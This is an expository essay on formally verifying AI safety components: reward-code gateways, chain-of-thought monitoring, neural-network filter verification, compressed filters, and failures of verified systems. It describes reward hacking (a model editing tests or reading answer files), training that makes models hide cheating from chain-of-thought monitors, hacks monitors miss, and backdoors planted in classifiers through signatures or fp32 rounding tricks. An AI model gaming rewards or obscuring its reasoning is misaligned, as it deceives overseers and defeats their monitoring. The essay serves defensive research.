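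It would be more practical to prove the correctness of one small gateway program that filters the input to all the reward code. It receives the full transcript, removes the reasoning and passes on only the answer, plus a token count if the owner wants a length penalty. Code that never receives the reasoning can't depend on it, so one short proof covers every task, including ones added later. Anthropic appears to be moving towards this design. The blog post *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026) describes new measures that hide the reasoning by default and put tripwires in the graders. A news summary on Webull gives the target as less than 0.1% of episodes.

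A gateway, like an action gate, works only if everything passes through it. If a task's reward code can open the training logs, or if the model copies its reasoning into a file that the grader later reads, the reasoning bypasses the gateway. Scanning is a good way to find such routes, so it makes sense to prove the gateway correct, keep scanning, and treat every hit as evidence of a route that the proof left out.

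### Correct code, wrong reward

Reward code can satisfy every property above and still train a model to do the wrong thing. Suppose a programming task gives a reward of 1 if all the tests pass. A model that edits the tests to make them pass gets that reward without solving the task, even though the code that checks the tests, forwards the score and applies the mask meets its specification. Researchers call this behaviour *reward hacking*.

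Anthropic tested the monitoring it uses to catch reward hacking in training. The monitoring detected about 90% of a set of realistic hacks often enough to rate them as severe. The hacks it did not reliably catch included stating a wrong answer so confidently that the grader accepts it, and doing only the part of a task that earns marks. No proof about the reward code would help with these, because the fault lies in the grader's judgement or in the choice of what to reward.

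In *CoT Monitoring* (2025), OpenAI researchers report that agents found more complex and less visible reward hacks as reinforcement learning was scaled up, and that manual monitoring was the only general remedy so far. This makes readable reasoning more valuable, because a monitor may find the plan for a hack in it even when the finished work looks fine.

### Pressure on answers can still change the reasoning

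Noninterference gives the reasoning only limited protection. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, a research note, describes experiments with the small language model Qwen3-4B in which penalties were never applied to the reasoning. In one, the model solved puzzles about which objects set off a detector, and lost reward whenever it used the word "detector" in its answer. In some runs, the word disappeared from the reasoning as well.

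Another experiment came closer to real misconduct. The researchers made a puzzle impossible to solve honestly, so the model had to look up or tamper with the solution in the file that checked its answer. When they penalised the phrase "ground truth" in the answer, the model almost stopped using the phrase in its reasoning but kept reading the solution from the file. It usually wrote "answer" instead, which would be unlikely to fool a monitor. More worryingly, when a language model acting as judge penalised any admission of reading the file, the reasoning also mentioned the cheating less often.

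The reason lies in the update, which in simplified form is

(r_task + r_penalty) × (g_c + g_a).

Here g_c is the change in the weights that makes the reasoning more likely, and g_a is the change that makes the answer more likely. The penalty depends only on the answer, as noninterference requires, but it multiplies both g_c and g_a. If reasoning without the forbidden word tends to lead to an answer without it, training reinforces that reasoning.

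One of the researchers proposed leaving the penalty out of the first part:

r_task × g_c + (r_task + r_penalty) × g_a.

A two-copy proof can also establish that changing the penalty never changes the factor in front of g_c. This doesn't solve the whole problem, because the same weights produce both the reasoning and the answer, and a model that learns to write harmless-looking answers may start to write harmless-looking reasoning too. Using separate models for the two sometimes preserved the word "detector", but the results varied a lot between runs.

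These are toy tasks, and the judge's penalty lowered the model's success rate by 11 percentage points, so the effect may be weaker in practice. Larger models may also separate reasoning from answers more sharply. Still, Redwood Research thinks it very plausible that this spillover, or training on the outputs of earlier models, affects the reasoning of OpenAI's models more than the accidental grading did. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research suspects something similar at Anthropic, whose models sometimes reason in the answer itself, which every grader is supposed to read.

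## What can be proved about a learned classifier that has no full specification?

The proofs about gates and reward code treated the learned part as an unknown function. A filter's operator would also like to prove things about that function, especially that it flags harmful text. That proof would require defining "harmful" as an exact condition on strings, which nobody knows how to do.

A list of forbidden phrases is an exact specification, but it misses paraphrases. A written policy can cover paraphrases, but only by using words like "facilitate" or "credible", which have no formal definition. The correct classification can also depend on facts that aren't in the text. "How do I pick a lock?" is an ordinary question from a trainee locksmith but a worrying one from a burglar, so no function of the text alone can classify both correctly.

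### Labels and larger models as specifications

Suppose people have labelled a million messages as harmful or harmless. "The filter agrees with every label" is an exact specification, and a computer can check it by running the filter a million times. But it doesn't restrict what the filter does with any other message, so a filter that memorised the harmful examples and let everything else through would satisfy it. Some of the labels will also be wrong, and a filter that meets the specification has to repeat those mistakes.

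A larger model could serve as a complete specification because it gives a verdict on every message, and developers often train small filters to imitate large ones. But the large model also makes mistakes and attackers can fool it, so the operator would still have to check whether it flags harmful text. The small filter will also disagree with the large model on some messages, so exact equivalence is false and cannot be proved.

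That leaves partial specifications. *MUC-G4* (2025), a paper on compressed networks, gives their general form:

for all x: if P(x), then Q(f(x)).

Here f is the network, P is a condition on its input and Q is a condition on its output. As with ordinary code, a verifier searches for an input x that satisfies P but whose output f(x) violates Q.

P has to describe its inputs in a form a verifier can use. If P is "any text of up to n tokens", a verifier that can only run the network may have to try every text, as *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 texts of ten tokens. Researchers therefore usually restrict P to a small region around one known input.

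### Robustness around one input

*Local robustness* means that small changes to an input never change the network's decision. If the input is a list of numbers x, the property is:

for all x′ with |x′_i − x_i| ≤ ε for every i: f gives x′ the same verdict as x.

For example, a filter might have two inputs and two ReLU neurons. The ReLU function returns positive numbers unchanged and returns 0 for negative numbers.

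1. a = x1 − x2
2. h1 = ReLU(a)
3. h2 = ReLU(−a)
4. score = 0.8 − h1 − h2

The filter blocks a message if its score is at least 0.5. One harmful message has x1 = x2 = 0.5, so a is 0 and the score is 0.8. Can an attacker get the message through by changing each input by up to 0.1?

The simplest method, *interval bound propagation*, computes each number's range in turn. Both inputs lie between 0.4 and 0.6, so a lies between −0.2 and 0.2. Each neuron's output then lies between 0 and 0.2, so the score lies between 0.4 (0.8 − 0.2 − 0.2) and 0.8. Since 0.4 is below the threshold, the method fails to prove robustness.

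No permitted input actually scores 0.4. That would require h1 and h2 both to be 0.2, but one of them is always 0 because a and −a can't both be positive. The interval calculation misses this because it bounds h1 and h2 separately.

*Branch and bound* recovers it by splitting the problem into cases. If a is at least 0, then h2 is 0 and h1 is at most 0.2, so the score is at least 0.6. If a is negative, h1 is 0 and the same argument works with the neurons swapped. The score stays above 0.5 in both cases, which proves that the filter blocks every permitted variant.

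If a case had failed, the tool would have split it again or searched it for a counterexample. For changes of up to 0.2, the input x1 = 0.7, x2 = 0.3 is a counterexample, with a score of 0.4.

With n neurons that could go either way, there may be 2^n cases, so a good verifier tries to get tighter bounds before it splits. Instead of fixed numbers, it can bound each neuron by a straight line. For a between −0.2 and 0.2,

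h1 ≤ 0.5a + 0.1 and h2 ≤ −0.5a + 0.1.

When the verifier adds these, the terms containing a cancel and leave h1 + h2 ≤ 0.2. This proves that the score is at least 0.6 without any splitting. In deeper networks the lines fit less well at each layer, so tools combine them with branch and bound.

### What the best verifiers can handle

An annual competition, VNN-COMP, compares these tools on the same problems. According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 13 tools took part this year. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a GPU. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Some of its results were:

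| Task | Parameters in the network | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classification | about 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | about 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Images, small transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Malware detection | 102,000–1.5 million | 121 | 29 | 0 |
| Images, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Images, the VGG16 network | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

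The number of parameters is evidently a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG16 is about 2,000 times the size of the transformers, yet α,β-CROWN settled all the VGG16 problems. Some of these let only a single pixel vary, which probably keeps most neurons either always active or always inactive. Transformers are harder for their size because attention multiplies quantities that both depend on the input, and linear bounds fit a product badly. The transformers in the competition had only two or three layers, and their designers had simplified them to make verification easier.

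Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. That would be a remarkable advance, but it needs confirmation. The benchmark's designers removed the images with known counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose a verifier that "proves" false claims.

Wrong answers are a problem in this field. The competition's organisers penalised the fourth-placed tool, NeuralSAT, 94 times and the winner once. These totals combine false proofs, which are dangerous, with missing or invalid counterexamples, which only waste time. One entrant, SobolBox, reports that a property holds based on samples from the network, and its developer describes these results as unsound. The competition now includes problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples, and its organisers want every tool to eventually supply a proof that another program can check.

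Networks also have to be trained for this kind of proof, which makes them less accurate. One image classifier in the competition was trained to tolerate changes of 2/255 in each colour value. It classifies 83.5% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove it both correct and robust on 66.0%. For a network of the same design trained to tolerate changes of 8/255, the figures fall to 57.2% and 35.5%.

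### From pixels to sentences

An image has an obvious kind of small change, a slightly brighter or darker pixel. Text doesn't, because replacing a word can move a message a long way in the network's input space. The sentence benchmark, safeNLP, gets round this in four steps:

1. Take a sentence that the classifier should recognise, such as a user asking a chatbot whether it is human.
2. Generate variants with typing errors, replaced words and paraphrases.
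3. Use an existing language model, Sentence-BERT, to turn each variant into a list of numbers (30 in this benchmark).
4. Draw the smallest box that contains all these points, and try to prove that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box.

This is the closest thing in the competition to a text filter, and its designers suggest that verified models could screen the inputs of larger systems. However, 662 of the 1,080 boxes (61%) contain a point that the classifier gets wrong, though some of these points may not correspond to any real sentence. A paraphrase that nobody generated can also fall outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply. The proof covers only the small classifier at the end, so Sentence-BERT, which does most of the language processing, remains unverified.

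Choosing the region of inputs that must receive the same verdict partly defines harm. "How do I kill a process?" is a routine computing question, but replacing one word gives "How do I kill a person?". If the region includes both, a good filter should fail the robustness requirement because it should give them different verdicts. If the region is too small, the proof covers only changes that no attacker would try.

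Robustness also does not show that the original verdict was right. A filter that wrongly allows a message may allow every variant of it too, and a filter that blocks every message is perfectly robust.

Some researchers would prefer a single *Lipschitz bound* for the whole network, which limits how fast the output can change as the input changes. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* argues against this for language models. The bound measures distance between lists of numbers, not between texts, and estimates of it become too pessimistic as they are carried through the layers. A strict bound also prevents attention from focusing sharply on one word, as many tasks require. For a filter, a sharp response to one word is often correct, because a single "not" can reverse the meaning of a message.

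### Is the compressed filter still the same filter?

An operator may want to replace a filter with a compressed version that has fewer weights or stores them less precisely. Here the original can be the specification, because the operator only wants to know what compression changed. If f is the original, f′ the compressed version and t the threshold for blocking, there are three natural claims:

- exact equivalence: f(x) = f′(x)
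- equivalence within ε: |f(x) − f′(x)| ≤ ε
- same decision: f(x) ≥ t exactly when f′(x) ≥ t

Each property is meant to hold for all x in some set. Exact equivalence nearly always fails after compression, because changing the weights changes the scores. It is a realistic goal when the weights stay the same and only the program around them changes, which is the case *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* covers. Its tool, Emerge, joins the two programs' graphs of operations into one and applies rewrite rules to find which intermediate results must be equal.

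Two filters that are equivalent within ε can still make different decisions, because their scores can fall on opposite sides of the threshold. As with rounding errors, the operator can allow for this by lowering the new filter's threshold by ε.

To prove such a bound, a verifier joins the two networks into one that takes a single input and returns the difference between their outputs. Suppose compression turns the last line of the two-neuron filter into

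score′ = 0.8 − 0.9·h1 − 1.1·h2.

The difference, score − score′, is 0.1·(h2 − h1). Each neuron's output lies between 0 and 0.2, so the scores never differ by more than 0.02. As with running two programs in step, analysing the networks together gives a much tighter bound than analysing them separately. The original score lies between 0.6 and 0.8 and the new one between 0.58 and 0.8, and these ranges alone allow a difference of up to 0.22.

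VNN-COMP adopted a new specification format this year that can refer to several networks at once, which is needed to state that two networks are equivalent. The operator might also have proved some property of the original, such as robustness around certain messages, and want to know whether the compressed version still has it. *MUC-G4* reuses the earlier proof to check this. It starts from a *minimal unsat core*, a set of conditions that cannot all hold at once but could if any one were removed.

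### Comparing part of a language model with its explanation

Equivalence within ε has been applied to parts of a real language model, though for a different purpose. To understand a model's internal workings, researchers often train an *interpretable replacement network*, which stands in for part of the model and whose neurons each correspond to a recognisable idea. A safety auditor could then watch for ideas such as "growing a pathogen". Ladner and Althoff (2026) ask in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* whether the replacement still behaves like the original when someone rephrases the input.

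In one counterexample, a message about cultivating a pathogen first activates features related to that meaning of "culture". After a small change of wording, the strongest features concern workplace culture, and an auditor who relied on them would let the message pass.

Ladner and Althoff define a region that covers every combination of synonyms without listing them. A 20-word sentence with five choices for each word has about 95 trillion versions, so they enclose the choices for each word in one continuous shape. A verifier then bounds the largest difference between the stand-in and the part it replaces.

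For one early layer of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, the difference provably stays below 1 in every coordinate. The match is loose, because the same changes of wording move the model's own internal values by about as much. The proved bounds were larger for later layers, and direct attacks also found growing differences, so overestimation by the verifier does not fully explain the increase. Training the stand-in with verification in mind cut the proved bound at layer 6 by about 90%, but only two or three of the 20 strongest features were still certain to stay among the strongest.

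Current verifiers can't propagate a region of values through the whole model, so Ladner and Althoff built a new region at each layer around the values they had observed there. This means the proofs also don't start from the text, and a rephrasing could in principle produce values outside these regions.

### Compact proofs of average performance

If a task has known answers, a verifier can also try to prove how often a network gets them right. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), by Jason Gross and colleagues, does this for the toy task of returning the largest of k numbers. Their network is about the simplest possible transformer, with one layer, one attention head, and none of the blocks of neurons that normally follow attention.

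The obvious proof is to run the network on every list and count the correct answers. This takes about a minute for lists of four numbers. For lists of 20, it would take about as much computation as training GPT-4, as Gross told Daniel Filan in *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*. Stopping early gives a weaker bound. If the network is always right, running it on half the inputs proves an accuracy of at least 50%.

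Understanding how the network works allows a shorter proof. Suppose it finds the largest number in a list by giving larger numbers more attention and then copying the number with the most attention to its output. The hardest lists for it have many numbers just below the maximum, because these draw attention away from the maximum. So the proof can group lists by their largest number, their second-largest value and their last number, and check only the worst possible list in each group. With 100 possible numbers, the 10^40 lists of length 20 fall into at most a million groups.

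The resulting bound is

accuracy ≥ the total probability of all groups whose worst case is correct.

In practice, the proof consists of a program that computes a bound from the network's weights and a separate mathematical argument that the program's bound is valid for any weights. A wrong theory of how the network works can therefore make the bound weak, perhaps 0%, but not false. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats the method as a way to grade explanations, since a faithful explanation gives a tighter bound from a shorter proof.

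The main obstacle is noise, meaning the many small terms in a network's computation that serve no purpose and roughly cancel out. A proof has to allow for the worst case, in which they all add up. If 1,000 such terms each add or subtract 0.01 at random, their sum is typically about 0.3, but in the worst case it is 10, and a short proof often can't rule that out. Gross and colleagues call this problem compounding structureless errors. They also couldn't much shorten the part of the proof about how the network copies a number to its output.

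Gross described follow-up work that tries to get round this. Some projects retrain a network to suppress the noise, and another builds proofs from a *crosscoder*, which translates a network's internal values at all layers into one list of features. Such a proof computes how accurate the network would be if the features described it perfectly, then bounds the error in that description. This saves work only if the effects of different features simply add together. If they interact, the proof may have to follow each input through the network separately, which it was meant to avoid.

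Gross told Filan that he had met no fundamental obstacle to larger proofs, but had shifted his aim from obtaining proofs to measuring explanations because proofs are so hard to get. A harm filter poses a further problem because, unlike the toy task, it has no formula for the right answer, so its accuracy can only be measured against labels. A compact proof would bound how often the filter's output matches the labellers' judgements.

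### Certificates from samples

Statistical certificates work for a network of any size, because they need only its outputs. The operator draws n messages at random from a distribution D, such as last month's traffic, and counts the failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% gives a p of about 3/n. So if 300,000 random messages produce no failure, the operator can be 95% confident that the failure rate on D is below 1 in 100,000.

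How much human labelling a test needs depends on what counts as a failure. If a failure is a wrong verdict, people have to judge every sampled message, but if it is a disagreement between the compressed filter and the original, a computer can make all 300,000 comparisons without any labels.

*SimCert* (2026) applies this idea to compressed networks. It argues that strict equivalence within ε hides useful information, because a network that exceeds the limit on 0.5% of inputs and one that exceeds it on 10% both fail. It therefore requires the limit to hold on at least a preset share of inputs. Two tools in VNN-COMP, NNV and n2v, also offer probabilistic guarantees. NNV's developers say this approach scales better to large networks than their exact methods.

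A certificate like this differs from a proof in what it allows. Compare

for all x in X: |f(x) − f′(x)| ≤ ε

with

for x drawn from D: |f(x) − f′(x)| ≤ ε with probability at least 0.99999.

The second statement can be true even if a certain phrase always gets a harmful message past the compressed filter, as long as people rarely write that phrase, so it offers little protection against attackers. The certificate also no longer applies when the traffic changes, for example when the filter is moved to a new language. Even if the traffic stays the same, a service with 10 million messages a day could have 100 failures a day without violating the bound.

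A compact proof of average accuracy has the same weakness, although it has no sampling error. Gross points out that his method can give rare inputs more weight, or can even be used to try to show that no bad input exists, but the bounds may then be much worse.

### The network on the chip is a different network

Like the kernel checkers, most network verifiers reason about real numbers, so they can prove something false about the deployed network. Consider a filter whose score is

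ReLU(x + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216

for inputs x between 0.8 and 1. Over the real numbers the score equals x, so a verifier can prove that the filter blocks every such message at a threshold of 0.5. But 16,777,216 is the number at which adding ones gets stuck in fp32. The sum rounds back to it, the score is always 0, and the filter lets every message through.

Any ordinary test would expose this crude example. But someone who supplies the weights could make the large number appear only when a message contains a secret trigger, and then neither the tests nor the proof would reveal it.

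The verifier's arithmetic can also be wrong, because it usually computes its bounds in floating point too. If the true lower bound on a score is 0.49999999, rounding may turn it into 0.5 and produce a false proof. A tool can prevent this by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. The developers of PyRAT, which came third in the competition, claim soundness for floating point when it runs on a CPU, but not when it runs on a GPU.

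VNN-COMP had to change its rules this year because of rounding. Earlier contests accepted counterexamples that violated the specification only within a small tolerance, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another got a counterexample to it accepted. Ladner and colleagues now run each counterexample through one fixed version of a standard program. If the output misses the value needed for a violation by at most 0.0001, the tool that submitted it still gets its points, but the result no longer counts against a tool that claimed a proof. They concede that this makes borderline cases reproducible but doesn't settle which answer is right.

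Running a filter in 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic makes it differ more from the network in the proof. The operator then needs either a proof that bounds the numerical code's error or a much slower verifier that follows the chip's arithmetic exactly.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Many operators get their filter from a supplier, who could plant a *backdoor*, a hidden mechanism that lets the supplier change the verdict on chosen inputs. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a supplier can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will find.

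The first construction uses a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The altered classifier checks whether certain small details of the input form a valid signature, and reverses its verdict if they do. The supplier, who holds the secret key, can slightly adjust any input to include a valid signature. Anyone else who finds an input on which the altered and clean classifiers differ has in effect forged a signature, which is believed to be infeasible. So more tests don't help an operator who can only run the classifier, though one who can read the weights might still notice the signature check.

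The second construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple kind of network whose first layer consists of random numbers. The supplier runs the normal training program unchanged but replaces the random numbers with chosen ones that look random. A proof that the training code is correct would therefore succeed despite the backdoor. To rule out the backdoor, the proof would also have to cover the source of the random numbers.

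This limits robustness verification. In a network with such a backdoor, a tiny change to any input can reverse the classification, so a sound verifier never certifies the network as robust. If a sound verifier were also fast and certified 1% of honest networks of the same kind, its certificates would provide an efficient test for backdoors, which the theorem rules out. Any fast and sound verifier must therefore fail to certify practically all honest networks of this kind.

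A successful proof remains valid despite the theorem. If a sound verifier shows that no permitted change to a message reverses the classifier's verdict, none of those changes is a trigger. But an operator can't treat a failed search as reassurance, because a verifier that runs out of time may have been given either a backdoored network or a clean one that is hard to analyse. The construction that withstands full inspection covers only simple networks, and the 2022 paper does not extend it to the transformers used as language filters. But larger and less regular networks are unlikely to be easier to inspect.

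### How far this is from a language-model filter

The standard version of Llama Guard 3, a filter that Meta released in 2024, has 8 billion parameters. That is roughly two million times as many as the sentence classifier in VNN-COMP, which has about 4,000, and about 100,000 times as many as the competition's transformers. The overall winner left 77 of 200 problems on those transformers undecided.

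Work on larger language models covers only pieces of them. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves bounds on attention in the first two of GPT-2's 12 layers. This version of GPT-2 has 124 million parameters, about a sixty-fifth as many as Llama Guard 3. The test at each layer used five text samples and 480 attention queries, each for one head at one position. The main difficulty is connecting the layers without letting the bounds grow until they are useless. Speed is less of a problem, at least for the first layer, where the method takes about a second per sample.

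Verification tools can sometimes handle a network with over 100 million parameters, such as VGG16, if the input region is small and the network's structure suits the tools. A comparable result for a language filter might be a proof that replacing one particular word in one particular message never changes the verdict. But if there are only 50 possible replacements, an operator can run the filter on all 50 versions. This also gives a certain answer, and it accounts for rounding if the operator tests the deployed system. Proofs become worthwhile when there are too many combinations to run, but current tools can't yet handle a large language model in those cases.

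For the operator of a filter, the four kinds of result would mean the following:

| Result | What the operator would learn | What would remain open |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness around a message | No change in the chosen region reverses this verdict | Whether the verdict is right, and what happens to other messages |
| Equivalence within ε | With a lower threshold, the new filter blocks all that the old one blocked, on the inputs covered | Every harmful message that the old filter missed |
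| Compact proof | A minimum rate of agreement with the labels | Which messages fall in the remainder, and whether the labels are right |
| Statistical certificate | A maximum failure rate on traffic like the sample, with a stated confidence | Messages that an attacker picks, and traffic that has changed |

Only the last of these is available today for a filter with billions of parameters. An operator who wants to switch to a compressed filter can run both versions on recent traffic and known attacks, and keep sending messages with borderline scores to the original. This is testing, and doing it on a large scale doesn't make it a proof.

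## What does a proof leave unproved, and how much is it worth?

Every proof about a program relies on things that nobody has proved, such as the specification and the chip. Together they form the *trusted base*, everything that must be right for the proof to hold of the running system. Anyone who relies on a proof needs to know what its trusted base contains. According to *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of verified software, Rushby introduced the idea of a trusted base in 1981 for computer security, where the safety of a whole system may depend on a subset of its parts.

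### From the specification down to the chip

Amazon's key-agreement routine x25519 has one of the smallest trusted bases of any production code. Kostic and colleagues report that Amazon proved the routine's exact bytes, run on a 64-bit Arm or x86 processor, compute the same result as an abstract mathematical specification. They list three main assumptions, none of which involves a compiler or assembler: that the specification is correct, that the processor model matches real processors, and that the proof assistant HOL Light is correct.

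If someone had typed a wrong constant into the specification, the proof would show only that the code computes the wrong function. For x25519, people would notice quickly, because Amazon's servers couldn't agree on a key with anyone else's software. A safety filter doesn't have to interoperate with other implementations in this way, so a failure of this kind would not expose a mistake in its specification.

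The processor model is a set of formulas for what each instruction does to registers, memory and flags. If the model omits that an instruction clears the carry flag (the bit that records the carry from an addition), a proof could rely on a carry that the real chip has erased. Engineers guard against this by comparing the model with real instructions on many inputs, so the proof depends on differential testing.

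a16z crypto's *Trust boundary and review guide* covers a project that builds its own proofs on the s2n-bignum models, and it lists what they leave out. A chip may lack some of the instructions that the model defines, or have a design error or a hardware fault. The project's theorem also doesn't cover timing, power use or speculative execution (work that a processor starts before it knows whether it needs the result), all of which can leak secrets. Mazzucato and colleagues' relational logic closes part of the timing gap for some s2n-bignum routines.

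HOL Light, like Lean and Rocq, relies on a small core program, so a bug outside that core can waste time but can't produce a false theorem. As a second safeguard, Lean has independent checkers, two written in Rust and one in Lean itself, alongside the original in C++ (Lean, 2026). A false proof would have to pass every checker the owner runs.

A proof about particular bytes is useful only if customers run those bytes. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, publishes notes listing the compiler versions and settings, such as Clang 10, that its proofs of the C code in its AWS-LC library assume. The proofs don't cover a library built with a different compiler. A May 2024 copy of the notes also shows that two of the proofs may not fit together. The proof of some elliptic-curve code assumes Fiat Crypto's specification of the underlying arithmetic, but the library can instead use s2n-bignum's arithmetic,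 which Amazon proved against a different specification. If the two specifications disagree, the combined code could be wrong even if both proofs are correct.

The calling program is also part of the trusted base. It has to pass x25519 the right addresses and enough memory, and use the result correctly.

Larger systems have longer lists of unproved assumptions. Those in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* include that about 1,200 lines of boot code and the hand-written assembly are correct, and that caches are managed correctly. The seL4 proofs express the hardware assumptions in formal logic, so a reader can at least see exactly what they are.

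### Where verified systems have failed

The most thorough study of such failures is by Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. They examined three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which keep copies of data on several servers and must keep them consistent when messages get lost or servers crash. All three had machine-checked proofs. The study found 16 bugs:

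| Location | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Unverified code connecting the proved part to the network and disk (the *shim layer*) | 11 |
| Verification tools | 3 |
| Specifications | 2 |
| The proved protocols | 0 |

The researchers searched for protocol bugs for more than eight months and found none. They did find bugs in other parts, which typically contain only a few hundred lines of code.

One shim-layer bug would be just as dangerous in an action gate. Verdi's server used line breaks and spaces to separate commands, but didn't mark the ones in a client's data. A client could ask for a key whose name contained a line break and a second command, and the server would carry out both. Suppose an agent asks to read a single file called "/work/notes", line break, "read /etc/passwd". A proved gate treats this as one path inside /work and allows it. If the unverified code behind the gate splits the text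 at the line break, the agent gets the password file.

Another bug occurred in code that Rocq had generated from proved source. If a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, a recursive function ran out of stack memory and crashed. The proof was still valid because it didn't account for memory limits.

The tool bugs are the most alarming. IronFleet's build program stopped reading the verifier's output at the line that gave the number of errors, so it missed the next line, which reported that the solver had crashed. IronFleet also shipped the solver with incompatible libraries, so the solver crashed every time and the build program accepted any program as verified, even one that asserted "false". The developers fixed this. Fonseca and colleagues recommend regularly giving a verifier programs that it must reject, which takes little effort and would have caught the problem at once.

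Fonseca and colleagues also looked at a year of bug reports for four widely used systems without proofs. All four had protocol bugs, 12 in total, which suggests that the proofs did prevent such errors in the verified systems. But the reports covered 555 bugs, and 390 of them were in storage on individual servers and in management tools. A proof of the protocol would have prevented about 2% of the 555. They warn against comparing bug totals between the verified and unverified systems, since the verified ones were prototypes with few users.

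Later cases mostly fit the same pattern. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) reports that most of the compiler's known bugs were in its last stage, which expands and prints assembly instructions and has no proof. A few were errors in the descriptions of processors, and two were in the front end. *Isabelle/HOL*, an article on the proof assistant used to verify seL4, reports that seL4's developers have observed no bugs in its verified parts.

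In 2026 AI agents wrote and proved lean-zip, a Lean version of the compression library zlib. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attack on it with fuzzers. In 105 million runs, the fuzzers found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but they found two bugs outside the proof. One was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n bytes, computed in 64-bit arithmetic. A 156-byte ZIP file could set n to 2^64 − 1, making the sum wrap round to 23. The runtime then read the file into a 23-byte space. This is the same overflow as in the obvious averaging function. It affected every version of Lean 4 until Lean's developers released a fix in April 2026.

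The other bug was in the archive parser, which no theorem covered. The parser accepted a header that gave the data's size as several exabytes, tried to reserve that much memory, and crashed. The lack of bugs found in the proved code is encouraging but limited evidence, because the fuzzers looked for crashes and memory errors, which Lean's design already makes rare, and didn't check whether the decompressed data were correct.

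### A dispute about verified cryptography

The most contested case is libcrux, a partly verified cryptographic library from the company Cryspen. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and the related library hpke-rs. Nine were in code without proofs. One of the nine caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal because the code stored bytes in the wrong order on some processors, and another was a missing mandatory check in x25519. The other four vulnerabilities were in specifications and proofs, including a wrong constant in the specification of ML-KEM.

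Cryspen had already replied to an earlier version of the criticism in February. Bhargavan (2026) wrote in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that nobody had found a bug in libcrux's verified code, and that the company documents which modules it has proved. He also gave figures for HACL*, an older library that Firefox and Linux use. Its 245,000 lines of verified source compile to 135,000 lines of C, and it also includes about 1,800 lines of unverified C. In nine years its developers twice found errors in the specifications, while users more often found bugs in the unverified C.

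Kobeissi's paper, last revised in June, contradicts the claim about libcrux, reporting at least four bugs in the part that Cryspen presented as verified. The two sides may partly mean different things. A wrong specification makes a proof worthless, but the running code can still be right, so "no bugs in the verified code" and "bugs in the verification" could both be true. A customer who reads "formally verified" needs to know about both kinds of bug. Kobeissi's firm, Symbolic Software (2026), also accuses Cryspen of blocking its account and closing its proposed fixes, though its version of the dispute is one-sided. Bhargavan and Kobeissi still both want developers to state exactly what a proof covers and to rerun proofs whenever the code changes.

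A second paper, *Verification Facade* (2026), discusses Hax, the tool that translates libcrux's Rust code into F*, the language of the proofs. If such a tool mistranslates the code, the proof is about a different program. SymCrypt's proofs depend on the translator Aeneas in the same way.

### How specifications fail

A specification can match its authors' intent and still be too weak, misleading users who expect more. IronFleet's servers receive some requests twice, because a client that gets no answer tries again. If the request is "add 1 to the counter", the server must carry it out only once. IronFleet's code discarded duplicates, but its specification didn't require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the proof still succeeded. The developers answered that their definition of the guarantee had never included duplicates.

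*Negative testing* means changing the code to see whether the proof fails. The researchers also built a tool that makes such changes at random. On three IronFleet functions, it needed an average of 377, 18 and 8,015 attempts to find a change that disabled the duplicate check and still passed verification. Each attempt reruns the verifier, so the method can be slow without a person to guide it.

A specification can also be *vacuous*, meaning that it is true whatever the code does. One of Chapar's examples concerns a user who uploads a photo and then a post announcing it. Anyone who sees the post should also be able to see the photo. The specification was supposed to check this, but it had the form

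if post = "Uploaded", then post is not empty

which is always true. The correct version ends with "photo is not empty". PocketFlow's proof about an empty list of tool calls failed in the same way.

Professional teams make these mistakes too. *Verifying Verified Code* (2021) re-examined a C library from Amazon that already had proofs, and found several serious errors in the specifications. Amazon had measured which lines the verifier reached, but some of the errors still went undetected for years. In one case, the verifier used a simplified stand-in for a function, and a bug in the stand-in hid an error in the specification. The researchers added *vacuity detection*, which looks for postconditions that no run can reach. A verifier reports these as true for every input because it never evaluates them. In response to one of the researchers' reports, Amazon audited the library and related code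 and found many similar problems.

Neither method helps if the specification is strong and precise but doesn't capture what the owner wants. Suppose the owner wants to keep customer data inside the company and writes the rule "never upload a file from /customers". An agent that copies ten customer records into an email obeys the rule. Negative testing finds nothing wrong, because the proof fails, as it should, whenever someone breaks the code that enforces the rule.

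The best protection against a wrong specification is to compare it with decisions that people already accept. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* describes how Amazon replaced the program that decides who may do what in its cloud. The team wrote a new engine in Dafny, proved that it met its specification and compiled it to Java. They also compared the specification with the behaviour customers relied on, using about 10^15 samples from production. This preserves any mistakes in the old behaviour, but it rules out most surprises. The owner of a new gate for AI agents has no comparable history of accepted decisions.

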